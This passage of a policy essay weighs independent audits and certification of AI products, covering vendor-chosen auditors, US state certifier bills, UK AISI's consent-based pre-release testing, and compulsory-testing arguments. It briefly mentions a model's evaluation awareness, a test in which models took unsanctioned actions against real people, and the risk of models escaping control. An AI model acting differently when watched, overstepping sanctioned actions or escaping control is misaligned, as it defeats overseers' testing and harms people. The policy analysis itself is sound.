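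Vendors have considerable say in their own audits. Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to submit and where it begins and ends. The vendor also chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. If each auditor wrongly passed a bad product 10% of the time, through honest error alone, a vendor who could quietly try five of them would have a 41% chance of at least one pass, assuming their errors were independent. Vendors would have less reason to shop around if they had to disclose every audit they started.

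### Proposals for independent assessment

Several American states have considered letting state-approved private bodies certify AI developers. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes bills and laws on these "independent verification organisations". One bill failed in 2026, and Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea. Connecticut passed a law creating a multi-year pilot in which its consumer-protection department may approve up to five such bodies. A certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not protect it completely.

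LawAI objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers. The legal benefit of certification makes this worse than in a purely private scheme, because an undeserved certificate could weaken an injured patient's case as well as mislead clinics. State approval of certifiers helps with competence but doesn't change who pays them. A state could keep the certifiers private but assign them to developers at random and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

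California has been more hesitant about compulsory checks. In 2024 its governor vetoed a bill that would have required annual outside audits for developers of the largest models. A 2025 state law requires such developers to disclose how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, but doesn't require them to use any.

In 2024, Australia's government proposed compulsory "guardrails" for high-risk AI, including tests before release and a conformity assessment. Its national AI plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead.

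The British government published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance in September 2025. It focuses on building up the profession through a voluntary code of ethics, work on the skills assessors need and a fund for new methods. It also addresses assessors' frequent difficulty in getting the information they need from developers. That seems the right problem to start with, because even a skilled and honest assessor can learn little from only what a developer chooses to show. But a voluntary programme can't force developers to show more.

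Support has also come from inside the industry. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for certification in October 2026. The month before, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026), by AIUC's co-founder, proposed that the leading AI companies set up a mutual insurer to enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents and pool safety research. The companies would pay for losses with their own money, so the incentive would be more direct than a commission. But a mutual with only a few members, all competitors, might agree on standards that don't inconvenience any of them.

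#### Access that depends on consent

UK AISI avoids most of these conflicts because it is publicly run and neither sells certificates nor insures anyone. But it can test a model before release only if the developer agrees.

This access allowed the Institute to measure Claude Mythos 5.2's evaluation awareness before the model went on sale. But a developer that expected an embarrassing finding could decline to provide its next model, or provide it too late for thorough testing. The need to keep developers cooperating could make the Institute more cautious about what it publishes, even if no developer threatens it.

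Consent also affects which models get tested. If the Institute examined eight of ten new models and found serious problems in one, nobody could conclude that one model in ten has them. The developers of the other two might have refused testing because they knew the Institute would find serious problems.

### Should outside testing be compulsory?

Those missing models are the first argument for making certification compulsory. In a voluntary scheme, a maker that suspects its product is weak can choose not to apply, and buyers can't tell it from one that lacked the time or money. Makers that do apply can choose what to submit, and some also choose who judges it. Kvist, who prefers a market solution, told Goldman that AI companies were already walking back their voluntary safety commitments.

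A second examiner can also reach a different conclusion. After the cybersecurity incidents of 2026, Anthropic and UK AISI interpreted similar evidence about newer models differently, and the public would know much less about that disagreement if only the developer had examined them.

Kvist argues against compulsory certification because top-down regulation is "hard to get right". There is no agreed test for general-purpose agents, and most of the European standards that might supply one don't exist yet. A law requiring certificates now would probably make existing schemes compulsory, weaknesses included. Makers would then work towards whatever the test measured, and buyers would trust the certificate more because the law required it.

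Outside testing can also do harm. A UK AISI exercise in July 2026 let models take unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Giving more testers early access to powerful models would create more places where a model could leak or escape control, and few organisations have the skills to run such tests safely.

Cost is another concern. To find 299 emergencies for one test of the message assistant, an outside laboratory would need about 3,740 messages. If three physicians each spent a minute on every message, the work would take about 187 hours in total. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one that had to pay for it every quarter might give up. A laboratory could spread the cost by using the same private messages to test several makers' products, though each use increases the risk that the messages leak.

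Compulsory outside testing still looks worthwhile for a product like this one. Physicians can say which answers are right, the clinics can say how many misses they will accept, and a few hundred hours of reading is a small burden compared with the harm of a missed heart attack. The law would have to stop the maker from choosing its tester and require the tester to publish the number of cases and misses. Otherwise, it would mostly create demand for more certificates like the existing ones.

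No pass mark for general-purpose agents is worth enforcing yet. A right of access would be more useful, because it would let a public body such as UK AISI test a model without its developer's permission and publish the results. Buyers and regulators could then decide how much weight to give them.
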